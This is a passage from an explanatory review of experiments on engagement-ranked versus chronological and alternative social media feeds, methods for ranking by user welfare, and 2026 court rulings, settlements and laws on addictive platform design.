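| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
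| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. After reading them, readers felt 0.17 SD worse about their opponents and 0.08 SD better about their own side. Readers also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but 0.12 SD happier. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the tweets' content, so readers' political bias is unlikely to explain them.

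Twitter's internal tests had already shown that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, which is a revealed preference for it. Users' stated preferences also slightly favour engagement ranking for tweets in general, but go against it for political tweets. The study therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that people dislike most of what engagement ranking shows them.

The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence. Twitter's recommendations affect which accounts people follow, and authors may have learned to write posts that the ranking promotes, so the chronological feed will already reflect some of the ranking's effects.

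### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to build a third feed for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and partisanship than the engagement-ranked feed.

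As a side effect, people saw less from the other side. Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own party, while attacks on the opposing party stayed about as common. Suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include three attacks on Democrats and three on Republicans. If she says no to the attacks on Democrats and yes to the rest, the new feed has half as many attacks, all of them on Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement-ranked one.

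When several tweets had the same score, the researchers put those without hostility first instead of ordering them at random. This small change greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without increasing the amount of content from the reader's own side.

Nobody used either of these feeds, and about half of the tweets the feeds could include came from the engagement ranking. A platform can choose from far more posts, and might find civil ones from political opponents that people would be glad to read.

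### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds, whereas researchers who study X or Facebook have to take the company's algorithm as it is. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, published in Nature in May 2026. The experiment randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of the very active and extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to promote.

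The engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives a lower figure, 57.3 percent, for political posts after the election. People with the engagement-ranked feed came to think their network was more hostile to political opponents. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the two accounts disagree about whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

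The engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic or outraged posts, so a small group of very active users can supply most of the reactions that push such posts into everyone else's feeds.

After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked feed. This is evidence that people don't need outrage to enjoy social media. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' engagement ranking only imitates the rankings of large companies, which use far more data and may behave differently.

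### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks that summer. Beforehand, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

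| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none in the second are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people's views 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by 0.02 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. Three times as many people took part in the switching-off half of the experiment, so a small sample can't explain why views didn't move back.

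Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27 to 11 percent. Some people who saw the activists' posts began to follow those activists, and kept following them when the algorithm was off. After the experiment, posts by conservative accounts made up about 24 percent of the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, compared with 15 percent for those who hadn't.

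Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but these people may have differed in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger desire for control.

Neither switch affected wellbeing, party loyalty or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. It is unclear how much of the political shift came from optimising for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, as one would expect from engagement ranking. But the conservative tilt could also reflect other choices by the company.

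### The Meta experiments

The asymmetry on X may help to explain why an earlier experiment found no detectable change in political attitudes or polarisation when users switched to a chronological feed, a result that reassured many people. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users this feed for three months, in a study with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. The users who were switched spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content. Related experiments on Facebook that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

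These experiments switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. If it still influences them through the accounts they follow, a few months without it may change little. The null results are good evidence that chronological feeds don't quickly reverse polarisation, but the experiments can't show what the algorithm had done earlier.

The comparison feed was also unusual. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. So for part of the study, participants with the ordinary feed saw less misinformation than usual. This makes it harder to judge how much misinformation Facebook's usual ranking spreads, although it doesn't by itself explain why attitudes stayed the same.

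### Hostile and toxic posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the position of one kind of post in the X feeds of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to any cooperation between the parties, and posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another, each with its own control group.

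Participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the 2.1-degree difference to about three years of the national trend. The effect is small on a 100-point scale, and the interval includes values close to zero, but the matching result in the opposite direction makes it more credible. Anger and sadness also fell by 4 to 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer hostile posts, but only in surveys that appeared within the feed.

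The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on engagement. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version published in Science in 2025 reported that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. In the 2024 analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility partly by promoting political posts in general.

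Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a clearer loss to platforms from hiding toxic content. For six weeks in 2022, their browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of the study's 742 users. It hid any post or comment that at least three in ten people were likely to call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, about 7 percent of what the group would have seen. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, time spent fell by 9.2 percent, or 1.3 minutes a day, and the number of advertisements seen fell by 27 percent. The group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, where the extension hid nothing.

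Revealed preference implies that hiding toxic posts made these people worse off. The researchers tested this inference in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. The researchers then asked how much pay they would want for reading similar posts in future. The evidence that they wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one was only suggestive. There was no difference for a merely profane post, which people found more entertaining than a milder version. Toxic posts can therefore attract clicks from people who would rather avoid them, but this doesn't apply to everything a toxicity filter catches.

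### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest and broadest of these experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans, or left them alone in a control group of 2,729. There were five alternative rankings:

- One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
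- One did the same and also demoted insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- One added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warm towards their own party. The ranking that demoted outrage and the one that added news had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 SD.

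Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the average effect on it was significant only at the 5 percent level. If the outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one such result would be 40 percent. However, chance is not the most likely explanation, because the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction and the average effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

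The ranking changes reduced time spent by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already been maximising time spent, changing it should not have increased that time. At least on X, some changes may reduce hostility without reducing use.

The changes reduced hostility between parties but did not clearly make people better off. They had no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

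### Why the results differ

The table lists the experiments in order of date. "Use" includes time spent and other measures of engagement.

| Platform and year | People | Duration | Change | Attitudes and perceptions | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | over 20,000 on each | 3 months | chronological feed | no detectable change | fell |
| Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, 2022 | 742 | 6 weeks | toxic text hidden | not a main outcome | −0.054 SD |
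| Twitter, 2023 | 806 | one survey | engagement-ranked and chronological tweets compared | 0.17 SD worse about opponents | not measured |
| X, 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | algorithm switched on or off | on: 0.12 SD more conservative; off: no change | on: +0.14 SD; off: no significant change |
| X, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days | hostile posts moved down or added | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | fell slightly with fewer hostile posts |
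| Bluesky, 2024 | 2,000 | 8 weeks | three custom feeds | engagement ranking made others seem more hostile | no change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386 | 6 months | five alternative rankings | 0.027 SD less polarised | down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet, while the Meta experiments measured general attitudes weeks later. A tweet can briefly annoy someone without changing their general attitudes. In the 2023 experiment on X, opinions about current events shifted but party loyalty did not, so a study that measured only party loyalty would have found no effect.

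Results from one platform may not apply to another. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different users, owners and ranking systems. Allen and Tucker (2025), in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, warn that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings.

The experiments also differ in how much of a person's use they changed. Browser extensions don't affect phone apps, where most people use social media. If the alternative rankings covered only a third of each participant's use, and the effect grew in proportion, covering all of it would reduce polarisation by about 0.08 SD instead of 0.027. A longer experiment gives effects more time to build up, but also people more time to get used to the new feed. Six months is long enough to show that an effect can last while the ranking stays in place, but none of these studies shows what happens years later.

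An experiment on a few thousand viewers doesn't change what creators gain from provoking people. If a platform demoted outrage for everyone, politicians and journalists might write less of it, and Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would then have a larger effect. That is plausible, given how publishers and parties described their response to Facebook's 2018 change, but creators might also find new ways to attract attention. The toxic-content experiment provides some evidence on ordinary users. People who saw less toxic text wrote posts and comments that were 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter. If everyone responded this way, there would be fewer toxic posts to hide.

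Participants also remain connected to people whose feeds haven't changed. Suppose a new ranking reduces a person's hostility by 4 points directly, and by another 3 if all their friends have it too. Changing only that person's feed would reduce their hostility by 4 points, but changing everyone's would reduce it by 7. *Open Platform Field Experiments (2026)* notes that effects can also spread to people outside the treatment group. If treated friends reduced hostility in the control group by 1 point, the measured difference between the groups would be only 3 points.

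*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Its model, fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, has separate parameters for which posts people see and which ones they retweet. In every month simulated, retweets fell modestly, people spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more.

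These results are compatible with the Meta experiments, because audiences can mix more without anyone's attitudes changing. The model reproduced monthly changes in retweeting well (a correlation of 0.86 with the real data) but reproduced changes in the separation of audiences less well (0.61). It takes the number of posts by each politician and news outlet from the historical record, so it leaves out any change in how creators behave.

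## Replacing or limiting the engagement objective

The field experiments mostly moved, hid or added particular kinds of post. A service can also change what its ranking formula maximises, or keep maximising engagement within limits. Either change usually requires an estimate of user welfare.

### Satisfaction surveys

The most direct method is to ask people, as YouTube does with its star ratings. A service surveys a random sample of users about single posts or videos, trains a model on the answers and adds the prediction to the ranking score:

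score = Σ *w<sub>b</sub>* *p<sub>b</sub>* + *w<sub>s</sub>* *ŝ*,

where *ŝ* is the predicted answer and *w<sub>s</sub>* its weight. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys. Random sampling keeps the most active users from dominating the data as they dominate likes, although those who choose to answer may still be unusual.

The predictions are weak, and one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. If both are normally distributed, the item with the highest prediction out of 100 has an expected answer only 0.5 SD above average, compared with 2.5 SD for a perfect model. Part of the problem is noise in the answers. If people's answers to the same question asked twice had a correlation of 0.5, the model's correlation with their stable opinion would be 0.2/√0.5 = 0.28.

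Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people mostly choose 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that it barely separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once tried to address this with a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

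In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12 percent. Companies have published little about how much engagement such changes lose. Several companies told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but others did not.

### Quality signals

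An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, from a classifier trained on their ratings, or from a rule of thumb such as how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere. Adding quality scores to the ranking usually lowers engagement somewhat at first. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

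Facebook ran the reverse experiment, removing some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and ad-filled pages, for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4 percent more posts after a month but were less active than everyone else after two years. A company that judged either change by a two-week test would have made the wrong choice, even by its own commercial standards.

Some platforms also look at who engages with a post. An internal Facebook study found that comments with reactions from across the political spectrum tended to be of higher quality than those with reactions from one side. But scoring posts this way can undervalue good ones that interest only one group, much as pick counts undervalued niche items.

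### What engagement still contributes

Defenders of engagement ranking reply that clicks and comments carry information about what people want, and that feeds get worse without these signals. Tests of chronological feeds provide some evidence for this. In the 2020 Meta experiments, the chronological feed cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. People Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day.

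Lower use could mean less overuse, so the content of the feeds is better evidence. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70 percent higher in Facebook's chronological feed than in its ranked feed, and 20 percent higher in Instagram's. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8 percent higher in the chronological feed. The ranked feeds also included quality terms, which probably account for some of the difference.

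Some kinds of engagement are also more informative than others. Workshop participants thought that bookmarks, follows and long comments predicted retention better than quick reactions. A service can therefore keep its engagement predictions and change their weights where they are misleading. In 2021, Facebook removed the weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they used modified rankings for political and health content.

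### Inferring welfare from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues try to infer users' welfare from when they come back. They assume that tempting content creates an urge to return that fades quickly, while content that was worth the time makes a return more likely over a longer period.

Their model is a Hawkes process, a type of temporal point process (a random sequence of events in time) in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The intensity *λ*(*t*) is the expected number of visits per unit of time at moment *t*, given the visits so far:

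*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ [*α*<sub>1</sub>*β*<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−*β*<sub>1</sub>(*t* − *t*′)</sup> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*β*<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−*β*<sub>2</sub>(*t* − *t*′)</sup>].

The sum runs over past visits, at times *t*′, and *μ* is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. Each past visit directly triggers an average of *α*<sub>1</sub> further visits through moreishness and *α*<sub>2</sub> through utility. These effects decay at rates *β*<sub>1</sub> and *β*<sub>2</sub> respectively, and *β*<sub>1</sub> is larger, so the effect of moreishness fades faster.

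Suppose time is in days, *β*<sub>1</sub> = 4 and *β*<sub>2</sub> = 1. A moreish session has *α*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 and *α*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, and a worthwhile session has the reverse. Each directly triggers 0.5 further visits on average, so they would score equally on a simple count of return visits. But the moreish session adds 1.7 visits per day to the intensity immediately afterwards and only 0.07 one day later. The worthwhile session adds 0.8 at first and still adds 0.15 one day later.

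The method learns two vectors for each user, one for moreishness and one for utility. It sets *α*<sub>2</sub> to (*x* + 1)/4, where *x* is the dot product of the utility vector with the average vector of the items in a session. For example, *α*<sub>2</sub> is 0.4 when *x* is 0.6 and 0.1 when *x* is −0.6. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the vectors, decay rates and *μ* that make the logged visit times most probable. The service then ranks items only by their dot product with the utility vector.

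Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimates approach the true values. The proof requires that the decay rates differ, that sessions are varied enough, and that what the service shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Most real feeds don't meet the last condition because they choose items partly based on recent visits.

The only tests used synthetic data generated from the model itself. Ranking by estimated utility gave the highest utility possible. Ranking by the sum of both vectors, which stood in for engagement, gave only about half as much, even when moreishness and utility conflicted only slightly. The paper doesn't measure how much engagement a service would lose by ranking by utility. One test used 1,024,000 sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many, so a service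 would have to pool data from people who behave alike.

A more basic problem is that the proof only separates a fast effect from a slow one. Calling the slow effect utility is an assumption, because habits can be slow too. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, use was still lower weeks after the payments had stopped. The method would count a lasting bad habit as a sign of welfare. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave long-term addiction out of the model, and warn that a service could use the same model to maximise daily users, possibly by making sessions more moreish.

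### Learning when to suggest a break

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, treat a user's interest as a resource that viewing uses up. They borrow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey:

d*f*/d*t* = −*αf* + *βzf*(1 − *p*)

d*z*/d*t* = *γz*(1 − *z*) − *δzf*(1 − *p*)

Here *f*, the "predator", is how often the user requests content, and *z*, the "prey", is their remaining interest, from 0 to 1. The app responds to a share *p* of requests by suggesting a break. Requests become less frequent at a rate *α*, and good recommendations make them more frequent at a rate *β*, but only while the user is still interested. Viewing reduces interest at a rate *δ*, and interest recovers at a rate *γ*.

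In the long run, use settles at

*f*\* = (*γ*/*δ*)(*k* − (*α*/*β*)*k*²), where *k* = 1/(1 − *p*).

This is highest when *k* = *β*/(2*α*), so the best share of breaks is *p*\* = 1 − 2*α*/*β*, or zero if that is negative. Suppose *γ*/*δ* is 10 requests a day and *α*/*β* is 0.4. Without breaks, the user makes 6 requests a day. With the best share of breaks, 20 percent, they make 6.25. Since a fifth of those requests lead to a break, they see 5 items a day instead of 6.

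To fit the equations, a service tries a few break rates on random groups of users and trains a model to predict how each person would respond. Saig and Rosenfeld tested this on simulated users built from a million film ratings. Breaks based on these predictions raised the long-term rate of use by 5.98 percent. Giving everyone the same fixed limit, chosen with hindsight, raised it by 5.74 percent, but a slightly stricter limit reduced use. The simulated users followed a step-by-step version of the same equations, so the gains may not carry over to real people.

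The objective here is still engagement, but measured over a longer period. Someone whose long-term use wouldn't rise with breaks gets none, even if they would like some. The method helps users only to the extent that overuse eventually drives them away.

### A floor under welfare

Constrained optimisation instead keeps engagement as the objective but requires a minimum level of welfare. If *û* is estimated welfare and *c* is the floor, the problem is to maximise E[*r*] subject to E[*û*] ≥ *c*. The Lagrangian combines the two:

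*L*(*π*, *κ*) = E[*r*] + *κ*(E[*û*] − *c*), with *κ* ≥ 0.

For a given *κ*, the best policy chooses the option with the highest *r* + *κû*, so *κ* acts as a weight on welfare. Training adjusts this weight until the floor holds, raising it while average welfare is below the floor and lowering it, but never below zero, while average welfare is above.

Suppose a feed can show clips with an engagement of 10 and a welfare of 0.2, or clips with an engagement of 7 and a welfare of 0.8. If average welfare has a floor of 0.5, the most engaging feed is an even mix, with an average engagement of 8.5, which is 15 percent lower than without the floor. The two kinds of clip score equally when 10 + 0.2*κ* = 7 + 0.8*κ*, so *κ* = 5. This is the engagement lost per unit of welfare gained, so raising the floor by 0.1 would reduce average engagement by another 0.5.

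Average welfare can be high even when a few users are seriously harmed. If 98 percent of users have a welfare of 0.54 and 2 percent have −1, the average is still above 0.5. A separate floor for the worst-off users would prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on a similar change to YouTube's recommender, which was meant to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5 percent of users who saw the most of it.

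How well the constraint works depends on how accurately *û* estimates welfare. A system that searches for the most engaging items above the floor will tend to pick those whose welfare *û* overestimates, another instance of Goodhart's law. How much engagement the system loses depends on where the company sets the floor. In a simulation, a related limit, the trust-region penalty on preference shifts, cut engagement by 30 percent.

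### User controls

User controls let people change their feed, through buttons such as "see less like this" or a choice between ranked and chronological posts. On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find and prompting people to use them.

The default setting matters more than whether a control exists. When Meta's users had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72 percent did, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35 percent left them hidden. Neither figure is a reliable measure of how many people want to see the counts.

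A control can improve everyone's ranking even if people rarely use it. Facebook trained a model to predict who would dismiss a post with the "X" in its corner. Using the predictions in ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 percent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. But groups can coordinate to report or dismiss posts they oppose, so some platforms cap the influence of these signals.

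### Paternalism, proof and competition

Somebody has to choose the survey question, the instructions for quality raters or the level of the floor. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. A company can try questions until one supports a demotion it already wanted, then present its own judgement as the users' opinion. Users' answers can also be a poor guide when the question wasn't chosen to produce a particular result. People may say they want more documentaries than they would be glad to have watched, and ranking by stated preference on Twitter mainly removed attacks on the reader's own party.

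It is also hard to prove that a new objective has helped. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD with 80 percent probability requires about 157,000 survey answers in each group of an experiment. If 2 percent of people respond, a company needs nearly 8 million users in each group.

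Any loss of engagement shows up within days. Some losses reverse, as YouTube's did, but others may not, and a company that accepts a lasting loss on its own risks losing users to its rivals. This is a reason to set limits by law, because a law can bind all the companies at once.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services in the United States from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have begun to sue over how the services work. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Her case was about design features, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The trial judge later refused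 to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta on different grounds, finding that the company had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, to decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance. According to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, he ruled in August that they were, because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers.

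The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal Meta presentation from 2020 in which arrows lead from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. But in Facebook's year-long test, described earlier, sending people fewer notifications eventually increased their use. Another presentation reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. The court found that problematic use is a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis, but accepted that many other factors contribute. It relied on health advisories, company documents and expert testimony, which can support a legal finding without showing how much of the crisis social media caused.

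The court condemned the engagement objective in its reasoning, but its remedies leave that objective in place. Meta must pay $567 million to reduce the harm. It must also limit teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day, and restrict notifications and contact from adults. The Jerusalem Post reports that the decree lasts five years and includes safeguards for AI chatbots, and that Meta said it would appeal.

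Biedscheid refused to order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay. He held that legislatures and government agencies should set rules for features used across the industry, and that restricting only Meta could threaten its viability. Tech Policy Press reports that he was also wary of conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. According to PPC Land, he also rejected the state's request for a child safety monitor.

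Four days after that ruling, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed attempts by Meta, TikTok and others to stop thousands of similar lawsuits. It held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't give companies immunity from being sued, so they can't appeal on that ground until a case is over. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about design, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts had ruled that Section 230 doesn't automatically block such claims.

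### The states' settlement with Meta

A trial of claims by a coalition of states against Meta began in California on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) describe the main changes for users under 18:

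- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total
- prompts offering to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed
- no display of like counts

These terms limit features and hours. Meta could comply with all of them and still rank posts by predicted engagement during the two hours that remain, unless the user switches to the non-personalised feed. Few people use ranking controls, so much will depend on how Meta words the prompts. Teenagers may also switch to other apps, where adults in the phone experiment spent more than half of the time they saved.

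To address competition, the settlement cuts the daily limit to one hour and extends the night block to nine hours if other platforms agree to similar terms. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, doubted that they would, since the other companies were not parties to the case. She also worried about ways round the controls and about teenagers whose parents don't supervise their accounts, Daily Journal reports, but she approved the settlement the same day. Individuals and schools can still pursue their own claims, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

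### Legislation and regulators

California's SB 976, which became law in 2024, comes closer to regulating the ranking itself. It bars services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and defines such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user to select or order posts. The law therefore targets personalisation, whatever its objective, so a personalised feed that ranked posts by predicted satisfaction would generally need consent, while one that showed everyone the most-clicked posts would not. SB 976 also restricts notifications at night and during school hours, and its age-check requirements start in January 2027. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law stand for the time being but blocked, on free-speech grounds, a provision on hiding like counts from minors. Meta has now accepted a similar restriction in its settlement.

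The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

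Rules for companion chatbots mostly concern disclosure and safety. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. New York has required a similar crisis procedure and regular reminders since November 2025. An earlier version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed that provision, so an operator can follow the California law and still train its chatbot to maximise return visits.
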